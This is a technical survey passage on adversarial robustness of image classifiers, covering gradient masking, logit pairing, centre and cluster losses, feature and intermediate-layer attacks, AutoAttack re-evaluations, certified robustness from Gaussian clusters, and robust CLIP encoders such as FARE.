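The third sign can be checked with arithmetic. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied had a reported accuracy of nearly 40 per cent on CIFAR-10 when an attack could change each colour value by up to 0.5, half its range. At that limit, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives all these identical pictures one label, which is correct for only 10 per cent of the test set because its ten classes are equally common. The paper that proposed the defence nevertheless cited the downward slope of its accuracy curve as evidence against masking. At a limit of 0.031, better attacks reduced the defence's accuracy from a reported 57 per cent to under 5 per cent.

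These signs don't cover every case. A network can pass all five checks and still fall to an attack that nobody has tried.

### Logit pairing on ImageNet

Adversarial logit pairing penalises the distance between the logits of an image and those of its perturbed version. Kannan and colleagues claimed that it achieved 27.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet against attacks that made changes of up to 16/255 and targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. Engstrom and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps in Kannan and colleagues' published evaluation code from 20 to 100. Accuracy fell substantially, the first sign that the original attack had not converged.

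They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. It cut accuracy to 0.6 per cent and made the network output the chosen wrong class for 98.6 per cent of pictures. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1 per cent. An ordinary network does about as badly at this perturbation limit, so pairing had added next to no robustness and had only made the attack slower. Plots of the loss around individual pictures showed a bumpier surface than in the ordinary network, sometimes with a dip close to the clean picture, and PGD needed more steps to cross it.

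Engstrom and colleagues also suggest reasons why the training failed. The objective includes the loss on clean images, whereas the min-max objective of adversarial training uses only perturbed ones. The attack used in training also targeted chosen classes, which is an easier test for the network than an attack that succeeds with any error.

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said the figures in their paper came from different networks, which they had not released. The 0.6 per cent applies only to the released network, so it doesn't strictly refute the claim for the others. Mosbach and colleagues add that the released network was trained on clean pictures, while Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training on batches that are half clean and half perturbed.

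To test that recommendation, Mosbach and colleagues trained their own networks and attacked each with the strongest PGD settings they could find. The perturbation limit was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other two datasets. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half perturbed pictures | 88.2 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| Half perturbed pictures, with pairing | 89.9 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
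| Only perturbed pictures | 88.0 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
| Only perturbed pictures, with pairing | 85.7 | 6.4 | 16.5 |

Pairing helped on all three datasets when half the pictures in each batch were clean. The gains on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet are larger than the point or so that chance would explain on 1,000 test pictures. When every training picture was perturbed, pairing made no difference on two datasets and hurt on the third. It also lowered clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by 4.2 points. Pairing may partly make up for a weaker form of adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues are more cautious, because the small gains might also come from a distorted loss surface that even their attack could not fully overcome.

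Their results also explain why networks seemed to gain a lot of robustness in the control experiment where Kannan and colleagues paired random clean pictures. When Mosbach and colleagues trained networks this way and attacked them with many restarts, accuracy fell from 62.4 to 4.1 per cent on MNIST and from 2.8 per cent to zero on CIFAR-10. They did not repeat the experiment on SVHN, where the original figure was 39.1 per cent, but gradient masking is the likely explanation there too.

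### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

The centre loss of Pang and colleagues pulls every picture towards a fixed point for its class, and the network assigns each picture the class of the nearest point. The defence computes class probabilities by applying the softmax to the negative squared distances to these centres, which serve as logits. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. These values are consistent with the spacing of the ten centres, which are 14.9 apart, because a picture that sits on its own centre has a squared distance of 0 to that centre and about 222 to each of the others.

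With a gap of 200, the softmax gives each wrong class a probability of about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent positive numbers smaller than about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The correct class then gets a probability of exactly 1, every term of the gradient above is zero, and PGD on the classification loss has no direction to follow.

Dividing the logits by a large constant makes the gradient usable again, but this lowered accuracy only from 24 to 18 per cent. One probable reason is that the rescaled loss initially gives all nine wrong classes similar weight. Their combined effect is to push the representation directly away from the correct class's centre, rather than towards any particular wrong class.

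Tramèr and colleagues therefore dropped the softmax and aimed at the centres themselves. For each wrong class $k$, they searched for the perturbation that minimises

$$\|f(x+\delta)-\mu_k\|^2 ,$$

and counted the attack as successful if any of these searches changed the label. This attack left under 0.5 per cent accuracy at a limit of 0.031. It is simpler than the original evaluation, as it needs neither the softmax nor the theory behind the placement of the centres.

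The two papers disagree about how the original test worked. Tramèr and colleagues write that it maximised the classification loss, while Pang and colleagues describe attacks on the centre loss. An untargeted attack on the centre loss would also have been a weak test, because that loss rises with any movement away from the correct centre, even movement that brings the input no closer to being misclassified. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent when higher values always mean a stronger attack, which is not true of distance from the correct centre.

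The standard test would have been enough in this case. In Croce and Hein's runs, Auto-PGD on the classification loss left the centre-loss network with 89.48 per cent accuracy, but Auto-PGD on the logit ratio reduced it to zero.

### Feature adversaries

An attacker can also ignore the labels and imitate another picture's hidden representation. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, choose a source picture $x$ and a guide picture $x_g$ from a different class, and solve

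$$\min_{\delta}\;\|f(x+\delta)-f(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 10/255 .$$

The perturbed picture, called a feature adversary, still looks like the source to a person, but the network represents it much as it does the guide. In tests on 100 random source and guide pairs from ImageNet, the network never gave the perturbed picture the source's label and gave it the guide's label 95 per cent of the time, even though the attack had not used labels.

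The perturbed picture's representation is much closer to the guide's than it needs to be to change the network's classification. In 71 per cent of the pairs, the two pictures had the same three nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer. Sabour and colleagues then fitted a normal distribution to clean representations near the guide. The perturbed pictures' representations matched it about as well as those of other nearby clean pictures did, so by this measure they were not outliers.

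Feature adversaries are a serious problem for any defence that recognises attacks by their distance from a clean cluster. A feature adversary can be close to the mean of the wrong cluster by every measure, including Mahalanobis distance, and the defence will then accept it as a typical member. Tramèr and colleagues used this method against a defence that classified pictures and rejected suspicious ones using features from an existing network called VGG. They altered pictures so that their VGG features matched those of a clean picture from another class, and the attack succeeded every time.

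Feature adversaries can also be used to test a network trained with an alignment loss. Sabour and colleagues attacked ordinary networks, which aren't trained to keep an image's representation from moving when the image is perturbed. If alignment has worked, no perturbation within the limit should bring a dog's representation close to that of a clean truck. An evaluator can measure this without the logits, so their scale doesn't matter. However, a failed imitation is weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker only needs to cross the decision boundary, which is much easier than reaching a particular point beyond it. An evaluator should therefore try several guide images per class, including those closest to the source, and still run the attacks on the logits.

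Closeness to a clean representation doesn't guarantee similar content either. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) found it easy to construct pairs of images that look completely different but have nearly the same representation in an ordinary network. A small distance between representations therefore reflects the encoder's behaviour, which is what the attacker manipulates.

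### Attacks on intermediate layers

Most attacks treat the network as one function from pixels to logits. LAFEAT, by Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *Piercing Through Adversarial Defenses with Latent Features*, also uses the layers in between:

1. Attach a small classifier to the output of each block of layers, and train these classifiers on the training set while the network's own weights stay fixed.
2. Add up the logits of all the classifiers, with a weight for each layer.
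3. Run PGD on a loss computed from this sum.
4. Give the perturbed picture to the original network, whose label alone determines success.

The gradient from an early classifier doesn't pass through the later layers, so it can still lead to perturbations that change the final label even if those layers mask gradients. Yu and colleagues tested this on seven defences with high reported accuracy under PGD, including feature scattering and the prototype conformity loss of Mustafa and colleagues. Perturbations computed by attacking a single early block often changed the final label where ordinary PGD had failed. They infer that the loss surface at the output can be flat while the hidden features still change sharply.

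A network trained with an alignment loss at the last hidden layer can be attacked through its earlier layers, because the loss does not directly limit what happens there. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks were still highly vulnerable to perturbations. An attacker cannot set hidden values directly and has to find a change to the image that produces them. The paper's attack through the hidden layers was about as strong as PGD.

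An intermediate-layer attack such as LAFEAT can cause more errors than PGD while moving the representation less. In *Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues compared 100-step versions of the two attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. LAFEAT produced the smaller average displacement at the last convolutional layer. In the hidden layers, the nearest class mean also identified the right class more often under LAFEAT than under PGD. Yet the network's final accuracy was lower under LAFEAT, at 37.05 per cent against 38.75 per cent under PGD. Ranking these two attacks by how far they move representations would therefore wrongly rate PGD as the stronger one.

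Jin and colleagues built a training method on this observation. Its training attack maximises the classification loss minus a penalty on displacement, so it favours small displacements, unlike the attacks that search for the largest one. The strength of the penalty varies at random, so training covers both kinds of perturbation. The network learns to classify the perturbed images correctly and to keep their representations in the last block of layers close to the class means.

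| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 38.75 | 38.02 | 37.05 |
| TRADES | 44.88 | 43.38 | 42.02 |
| Jin and colleagues' method | 42.92 | 42.52 | 43.08 |
| Their method with TRADES | 45.80 | 43.69 | 45.35 |

LAFEAT is the strongest attack on the first two networks but not on the last two, so the LAFEAT column alone exaggerates the method's benefit. Comparing the lowest figure from each row gives the method a gain of 5.5 points over adversarial training and 1.7 over TRADES. Jin and colleagues also tuned the penalty to produce displacements roughly midway between those of PGD and LAFEAT, which partly fits the method to an attack used in the test. A fairer test would train new intermediate classifiers and choose new layer weights for attacking their networks in particular.

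### A test for a cluster-based defence

The right attack on a cluster-based defence depends on whether the network still uses the clusters after training. Many of these methods use them only during training, and an ordinary linear layer then chooses the label. In that case, the attack's loss should use that layer's logits and omit the cluster distance. Tramèr and colleagues advise against adding loss terms that an attack doesn't need, since each one can steer the search away from inputs the network misclassifies.

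If the nearest cluster determines the label, the attack should compare distances. Let $d_a$ be the distance that the defence uses from the perturbed representation to cluster $a$, and let $C_y$ be the set of clusters of the correct class. For each cluster $c$ of a wrong class, the evaluator maximises

$$M_c = \min_{a\in C_y} d_a^2 - d_c^2 .$$

This loss is positive exactly when the wrong cluster is closer than every cluster of the correct class, so it is consistent. It has no softmax that could saturate. The attack runs one search for each wrong cluster, so with ten classes and four clusters in each, it takes 36 searches per picture.

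$M_c$ must use the minimum over the correct class's clusters. Suppose a class has centres at 2 and 12 on a line, a rival class has its centre at 8, and the clean picture lies at 2. An attack that maximises the distance from the picture's own cluster might move it to 12, which is still in the right class. $M_c$ is −16 there, correctly showing that the attack has failed. At 8, $M_c$ is +16 and the label is wrong.

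Some defences also reject a picture whose distance to the nearest cluster exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The attacker then has to get a wrong label and avoid rejection. The attacker can do both by maximising the smaller of $M_c$ and $\tau^2-d_c^2$, which is positive only when both are. A feature adversary aimed at a clean member of the wrong cluster is a good alternative starting point. If the defence computes Mahalanobis distance with a pseudo-inverse and assigns labels with a linear layer, the evaluator should also search the directions in which the cluster has zero variance, since changes in those directions don't affect the distance.

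ACSR rebuilds the picture before classifying it, so an attack must also account for the rebuilding. The rebuilt picture resembles the original, so the attacker can run the rebuilding as usual but treat it as making no change when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke similar defences this way, although the attack often needed more steps because the gradients were inexact. The attacker can also choose a wrong cluster in advance, search for a perturbation that makes ACSR select it, and repeat this for every wrong cluster.

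All these attacks should also be run on a second network with the same architecture, starting weights and adversarial training but no cluster term. If both networks have 45 per cent accuracy under attack, the cluster term has not improved robustness, however many attacks the defended network withstood.

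## Which methods kept their robustness when re-tested

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on networks from 35 papers, including several networks trained by matching or clustering representations. The original researchers published or supplied the seven CIFAR-10 networks below. The "Published" column gives the robust accuracy from the original paper. The last two columns give the accuracy under two of AutoAttack's four attacks, each run alone.

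| Training method | Architecture | Clean | Published | AutoAttack | Auto-PGD, classification loss | Auto-PGD, logit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 84.92 | 56.43 | 53.08 | 55.28 | 53.10 |
| Triplet loss with adversarial training | WRN-34-10 | 86.21 | 50.03 | 47.41 | 49.65 | 47.44 |
| Plain adversarial training | WRN-34-10 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 |
| Centre loss with adversarial training | ResNet-32 | 80.89 | 55.0 | 43.48 | 57.07 | 43.50 |
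| Feature scattering | WRN-28-10 | 89.98 | 60.6 | 36.64 | 64.42 | 37.29 |
| Prototype conformity | ResNet-110 | 89.16 | 32.32 | 0.28 | 8.16 | 1.13 |
| Centre loss alone | ResNet-110 | 93.52 | 31.4 | 0.00 | 89.48 | 0.00 |

The perturbation limit was 8/255, except for TRADES, where it was 0.031, or about 1 per cent smaller. It is unclear whether the prototype network was trained adversarially. Its published figure of 32.32 per cent matches neither the 27.2 per cent that Mustafa and colleagues gave for their loss alone nor the 46.7 per cent they gave for the loss combined with adversarial training.

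TRADES, the triplet loss and plain adversarial training each lost about three points when re-tested with AutoAttack, so their order stayed the same. The triplet loss led plain adversarial training by 3.0 points in the published figures and by 3.4 in the re-test. Feature scattering went from 13.6 points above plain adversarial training to 7.4 points below it.

### When two attacks disagree

The feature-scattering network kept 64.42 per cent accuracy under the Auto-PGD attack on the classification loss, but only 37.29 per cent under the Auto-PGD attack on the logit ratio. At least 2,713 of the 10,000 test pictures were therefore classified correctly under the first attack but not the second, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

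Results from Square Attack suggest the same problem. The attack, which does not use gradients, cut the feature-scattering network's accuracy to 59.12 per cent, a larger drop than the attack on the classification loss caused. On a network trained with plain adversarial training, Square Attack was the weaker of the two attacks and left accuracy at 53.10 per cent.

The loss was only part of the problem. Croce and Hein also ran an untargeted version of the logit-ratio attack with five random restarts, which left feature scattering with 48.96 per cent accuracy. Targeting nine wrong classes in turn lowered its accuracy by another 11.7 points, compared with only 1.8 points for plain adversarial training. This may be because Zhang and Wang trained with heavily softened labels, which push the scores of all the wrong classes towards the same value. An untargeted attack may then keep switching between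 wrong classes without getting far towards any of them.

A published figure can be wrong even when the two attacks agree. Their results for the prototype network differ by only seven points, but its published accuracy was 32 points too high. The original evaluation had used far fewer than 100 steps, and 100 steps of Auto-PGD on the ordinary classification loss were enough to reduce accuracy to 8.16 per cent.

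### Added to adversarial training, or used in its place

The table suggests that a matching term keeps a gain of a few points when it is added to adversarial training with labels, but fails when it replaces that training. The evidence that it fails as a replacement is strong. The centre loss alone left no robustness. Feature scattering trains on perturbed pictures but chooses the perturbations without using labels, and it ended up less robust than plain adversarial training.

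The evidence for a lasting gain is weaker. The triplet-loss network and the plain adversarially trained network share an architecture, but different groups trained them. A later ResNet-50 from Mądry's laboratory, trained adversarially without a matching term, scored 49.25 per cent under AutoAttack, 1.8 points better than the triplet network and 5.2 points better than the laboratory's own earlier network. Changes in architecture and training set-up can therefore matter more than the triplet loss did. Mao and colleagues compared the triplet loss with their own baseline and found a lead of 4.8 points, but they measured it with PGD rather than AutoAttack.

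The choice of checkpoint matters about as much, because robust accuracy often peaks partway through training and then declines. Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, trained a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.58 per cent at the best checkpoint and 41.90 per cent at the last. A method could therefore gain more than four points over its baseline just by stopping earlier.

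When the centre loss was combined with adversarial training, robust accuracy fell 11.5 points in the re-test, to 43.48 per cent, which is close to the result for plain adversarial training on a much larger network. The comparison can't show whether the centre loss helped, because it doesn't include a ResNet-32 adversarially trained with an ordinary loss. The 13.6-point gap between the method's two Auto-PGD results shows that Pang and colleagues' published figure depended on a weak attack.

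Architecture does not explain the failures, since robust accuracy in Croce and Hein's results for WRN-34-10 ranges from 0.26 per cent, for a method unrelated to matching, to 53.08 per cent for TRADES. More training data had a larger effect than any matching term except the one in TRADES. The best CIFAR-10 network in the comparison, a WRN-28-10 trained with extra unlabelled images, reached 59.53 per cent. Feature scattering used the same architecture and scored 23 points lower.

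Later experiments also count against the part of the rule that says adding a matching term helps. In tests by Mosbach and colleagues, logit pairing added no robustness once every training image was perturbed, and Waseda and colleagues found that a plain feature-matching loss made a WRN-34-10 five points less robust. Training on perturbations that change the label seems necessary, and adding a matching term sometimes helps.

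### Clusters as cause or by-product

Adversarially trained networks tend to group related classes together, and several researchers have tried to make them more robust by strengthening this grouping. Bai and colleagues found the grouping by removing the non-linear steps from a trained network, which left a single linear map from the 3,072 colour values to the ten class scores, with one vector of weights per class. In adversarially trained networks, the vectors of the six animal classes pointed in nearly the same direction, as did those of the four vehicle classes, and the two groups pointed in opposite directions. Networks with ordinary training showed no such clear division. In the complete networks, the mean hidden representations of the classes formed similar groups.

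Bai and colleagues then used adversarial training with an added penalty that pulls the scores of all animal classes towards one average and those of all vehicle classes towards another.

| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, best checkpoint | 84.20 | 50.12 | 46.58 |
| With the penalty, best checkpoint | 85.43 | 52.54 | 47.21 |
| Adversarial training, last checkpoint | 84.27 | 46.50 | 41.90 |
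| With the penalty, last checkpoint | 85.53 | 47.78 | 43.21 |

They emphasise the penalty's gain of 1.31 points under AutoAttack, but that is at the last checkpoint. At the best checkpoint, the one anyone would deploy, the penalty added 2.4 points under PGD but 0.63 points under AutoAttack, so about three-quarters of the apparent improvement disappeared under the stronger attack.

Even the remaining gain may have little to do with clusters. When PGD attacks on an adversarially trained network succeeded, the network nearly always misclassified an animal as another animal or a vehicle as another vehicle. The penalty therefore strengthens a separation between the two groups that already exists. It also brings the scores for classes such as "cat" and "dog" closer together, and these are the classes the network confuses. The penalty resembles the penalties on logit size that Summers and Dinneen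 studied, and it may help for the same reasons.

Jin and colleagues ran a more direct test by pulling perturbed images towards the mean of their own class. Their method gained 4.5 points under AutoAttack on a ResNet-18, but on a WRN-28-10, accuracy fell from 44.24 to 44.10 per cent. Adding the method to TRADES gained 0.3 points on the smaller network and 0.7 on the larger. With a million generated images, TRADES scored 63.46 per cent without the method and 63.56 with it.

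The 4.5-point gain was also measured against an unusually weak baseline. Jin and colleagues trained for 200 epochs without data augmentation (the random cropping and flipping that normally keeps a network from memorising its training pictures). Their ResNet-18 with the cluster term was less robust than Bai and colleagues' best ResNet-18 without one. The term may have reduced overfitting, which would explain why it adds so little when the network trains on a million extra pictures.

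The cluster term does better under LAFEAT, which attacks through the intermediate layers. LAFEAT cut the accuracy of the plain WRN-28-10 to 41.71 per cent, compared with 43.75 per cent for the network trained with the term. If each network is judged by the lower of its AutoAttack and LAFEAT scores, the term added 2.0 points to the WRN-28-10 and 0.7 to TRADES with a million generated images. As with the smaller network, some of this gain may come from the similarity between the training attack and LAFEAT.

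Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023), in *k\* Distribution*, found that robust networks have looser clusters than ordinary networks on ImageNet, the opposite of what we would expect if tight clusters caused robustness. They rank each picture's neighbours in representation space from nearest to furthest and find the position of the first one from another class. Dividing this position by the number of pictures in the class gives $k^*$, which is high for a picture deep inside a compact cluster and low for one with neighbours from other classes close by. They call a class clustered if most of its pictures have high values, and fractured if most have low values with a thin tail of higher ones.

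| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Fractured classes | Clustered classes | Mean $k^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.15 | 935 | 9 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 65.28 | 975 | 5 | 0.07 |
| WideResNet-50 | Ordinary | 81.41 | 650 | 215 | 0.26 |
| WideResNet-50 | Adversarial | 69.22 | 895 | 39 | 0.11 |
| ViT-B (a transformer) | Ordinary | 75.53 | 652 | 199 | 0.26 |
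| ViT-B | Adversarial | 72.88 | 823 | 94 | 0.15 |

The test set has 50 pictures for each of 1,000 classes, so a mean of 0.26 puts the first neighbour from another class at about thirteenth place, and 0.11 puts it at fifth or sixth. The robust networks' lower accuracy on clean pictures would by itself bring more of these neighbours nearby, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer lost under three points of accuracy and still gained 171 fractured classes. The ordinary and robust versions also came from different sources, so they may differ in other ways besides adversarial training.

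This fragmentation is compatible with the groups that Bai and colleagues found. If training moves cats and dogs closer together, the animals form a tighter group, and a dog is more likely to have a cat among its nearest neighbours. This fits Bui and colleagues' finding that adversarial training brings the classes closer together. A low $k^*$ does no harm by itself, since a linear layer can separate two classes even when their members are close neighbours.

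These studies give little reason to think that tight clusters cause robustness. Robust networks don't reliably have them, and forcing them onto a network that already has good adversarial training changes its accuracy under AutoAttack by about one percentage point or less.

### The leading networks in 2026

The best scores have risen a good deal since these re-tests. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) put the leading results on CIFAR-10 at around 60 per cent of the baseline. A 2023 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined scores 71.07 per cent, and the highest score in Bunzel's 2026 survey of the ranking is 75.28 per cent.

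Matching hidden representations has played little part in this rise. The recent high-scoring networks in Salvatore and colleagues' sample come from research on better architectures, better generated training images, scale, and a revised form of the KL divergence. Matching outputs has played a larger part, since one of the most successful recipes uses TRADES on large numbers of generated images. TRADES is the only matching method from the 2020 table that is still clearly near the top.

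Among the hidden-matching methods, the transformer that Huang and colleagues aligned with a diffusion model came closest to the leaders. It scored 72.03 per cent, about three points below the highest entry, and the alignment term contributed less than one point of its score.

### Exponential misalignment

Even the leading networks label a huge variety of meaningless pictures as members of a class. Salvatore and colleagues call this exponential misalignment, because the volume of a set usually grows exponentially with its dimension. To explore the pictures that a network confidently labels "dog", they start from random noise and change the pixels by gradient ascent until the network gives "dog" a probability above 90 per cent. They repeat this from many starting points and measure how the resulting pictures vary.

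Their main measure is the participation ratio,

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the pictures along the $j$-th principal direction. Four directions with equal variances give a ratio of 4. If one variance is 9 and the other three are 1, the ratio is 144/84, or about 1.7. It therefore counts the directions that matter most. In the strict sense, the set has all 3,072 dimensions in every continuous network, because a small enough change to a picture with a probability above 90 per cent keeps it above 90.

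In a network with 43.21 per cent robust accuracy, the ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and all the pictures looked like noise. In the network with 71.07 per cent, it was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and some of the pictures for these classes were recognisable. These lower ratios are still well above the ratio of about 10 for natural photographs.

CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned pictures, is no better in this respect. Its input pictures have 150,528 colour values, and the set of pictures that match "a photo of a bedroom" has a ratio above 135,000. The set that matches a string of random letters is about as large.

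To explain why high dimension should make attacks easy, Salvatore and colleagues calculate the distance from a random point to a random $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in $D$-dimensional space. When the ellipsoid is large and $d$ is small, the expected squared distance is about $(D-d)/6$, because each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. With ellipsoids of a realistic size, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 as $d$ grows to 3,072, so the distance falls from about 22 to about 7. The model correctly predicts that attacks get easier as $d$ grows, but it doesn't explain why perturbations as small as 8/255, which have a length of at most 1.74, succeed.

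The correlation between dimension and robustness could also arise because Salvatore and colleagues use the same 90 per cent confidence threshold for every network. Ordinary networks often give correctly classified test pictures more than 95 per cent confidence, while robust ones typically give them 60 to 70. For a robust network, the threshold therefore selects pictures that are more extreme than real photographs, and that alone might lower the measured dimension. Training a network to reduce the dimension would test the link directly, but none of the 18 networks was trained this way.

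These results matter for cluster losses because a cluster's size in representation space doesn't limit how many pictures the encoder maps into it. Training can shrink the cluster for dogs to almost a point, and the encoder may still map a vast set of noise pictures there. An alignment loss is computed only on the training pictures and small perturbations of them, so it has no direct effect on the noise from which this search begins.

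### Certificates from Gaussian clusters

Clusters can also serve as the classifier itself, and their simple geometry then allows a robustness calculation for each picture. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, build such a classifier in three steps:

1. Take FARE-4, a version of CLIP's image encoder with adversarial fine-tuning, and freeze it.
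2. Train a few layers on top of it that produce 128 features, with a loss that separates the classes and makes each one spread evenly in all directions.
3. Fit a mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ to each class, and record its share $\pi_k$ of the training pictures.

The classifier chooses the class with the highest value of

$$q_k(z) = -(z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k) - \log\det\Sigma_k + 2\log\pi_k .$$

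The first term is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance. The other two correct for the cluster's size and for how common the class is. This rule is quadratic discriminant analysis.

If the best class leads the runner-up by $m$, the representation can move in any direction by

$$\rho = \frac{m}{\sqrt{c^2+\kappa m}+c}$$

without a change of label. Here $c$ is half the steepest rate at which the lead over any rival falls at $z$, and $\kappa$ allows for differences in shape between the clusters. It is zero when all the covariance matrices are equal. Take two equally common classes on a line, with means at 0 and 4 and a variance of 1. A picture at 1 has squared distances of 1 and 9, so its lead is 8. The lead falls at a rate of 8, which makes $c$ equal to 4, and $\rho$ is 8/(4 + 4) = 1. This is exactly the distance to the boundary at 2.

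The safe distance for the pixels is $\rho$ divided by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, which applies only near that picture. If the constant is 2, the picture in the example is safe from any perturbation shorter than 0.5. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and whose calculated safe distance is at least a given length.

| Dataset and perturbation length | Emmanouilidis and colleagues | Best earlier method they list |
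|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 78.2 | 60.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 45.7 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 31.1 | 42.2 |

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.14 per cent. The better method on ImageNet uses a diffusion model to remove noise and takes 36 minutes per picture, compared with under three minutes for the Gaussian classifier.

The word "certified" is too strong for these figures, because Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate the local Lipschitz constant instead of proving an upper bound on it. They use CLEVER, which samples gradients at points around the picture and extrapolates to the largest. Sampling can miss a small region where the encoder is much steeper, and an attacker would look for such a region. If the true constant is twice the estimate, the true safe distance is half the stated one. The earlier methods in the table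 use randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote, and their guarantees need no such estimate. The 18-point lead at length 0.5 should therefore be checked with strong attacks inside the stated distance, since a single success would disprove the certificate for the picture attacked.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues need the Gaussian assumption only to predict certified accuracy from the fitted clusters. The formula for $\rho$ doesn't depend on it, because the formula follows from the classifier's rule and holds wherever the representations lie. If the KL divergence between the real representations and the fitted mixture is at most $\varepsilon$, certified accuracy is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ lower than the mixture implies. That is up to 10 percentage points for a divergence of 0.02, and for a divergence of 2 the bound reaches 100 points and guarantees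 nothing. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report that every class passed a statistical test for normality, but passing the test doesn't show that the divergence is small.

The distances in the table are also small compared with the usual threat. Guaranteeing robustness to every change of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would require a safe distance of 1.74, and certified accuracy is already down to 40.5 per cent at a distance of 1.0.

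## The same objective in image-text encoders and chat models

The encoder behind those Gaussian certificates, FARE-4, was itself trained by representation matching. It starts from CLIP, a pair of networks trained together on 400 million captioned pictures. One network encodes images and the other encodes text as vectors called embeddings, and training makes the embeddings of a picture and its caption similar. To classify a picture, a user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each possible label, and CLIP picks the sentence whose embedding makes the smallest angle with the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on those labels. Developers also build CLIP's image encoder into larger systems such as LLaVA, which passes the image embeddings to a language model that describes the picture or answers questions about it.

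An image-text encoder used for many tasks has no single list of labels, and the systems built on it depend on its original embeddings. A loss that keeps the embeddings of perturbed images close to the original embeddings of the clean images needs no labels and helps the encoder stay compatible with those systems.

### Text labels or the original embedding

An earlier method, TeCoA, applies ordinary adversarial training to CLIP's image encoder, with sentences in place of a classifying layer. Let $\phi$ be the image encoder, $\psi$ the text encoder, $t_k$ the sentence for class $k$ and $\tau$ a temperature. The loss on a perturbed picture is

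$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\psi(t_y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\psi(t_k))/\tau\big)} .$$

TeCoA's training sentences usually name the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out that training on only these sentences can badly distort how pictures relate to classes outside ImageNet. They add that the cosine ignores an embedding's length, so the length can change arbitrarily, even though systems such as LLaVA use it. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) also concludes that TeCoA overfits to the class-name sentences and neglects the rest of what a picture shows.

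The alternative from Schlarmann and colleagues, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{orig}}$, and trains on

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2 .$$

This is a pairwise loss with a frozen target, as in ARREST, but without a classification loss. A small loss also keeps the clean embedding near the original. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the similarity between a picture and any sentence then changes by at most

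$$\frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|}{\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|} .$$

If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one lies 0.5 away, its similarity to any sentence changes by at most 0.1. Whether the label stays the same depends on how much more similar the correct sentence was than the next closest one, just as the safe displacement for a classifier depends on its logit gap.

The training attack maximises the distance between the adversarial and clean representations. In a classifier, this can waste effort on directions that don't affect the predicted class. Maximising distance is easier to defend with CLIP, because a user may later write a sentence that depends on a direction that seemed harmless during training.

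### Clean and robust results

Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE for two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2 per cent of the computation of CLIP's original training. In the table, the number after each name is the perturbation limit in training, in units of 1/255. The accuracy figures are averages over 13 datasets not used in training. The caption columns give LLaVA's scores on COCO, a set of photographs, with each encoder swapped in and nothing else retrained. CIDEr measures how well a caption agrees with captions written by people, and it can exceed 100.

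| Image encoder | Zero-shot accuracy, clean | Zero-shot accuracy, 4/255 | Caption score, clean | Caption score, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 115.5 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA-2 | 60.0 | 27.0 | 98.4 | 30.3 |
| FARE-2 | 67.0 | 20.5 | 109.9 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA-4 | 54.2 | 31.9 | 88.3 | 35.3 |
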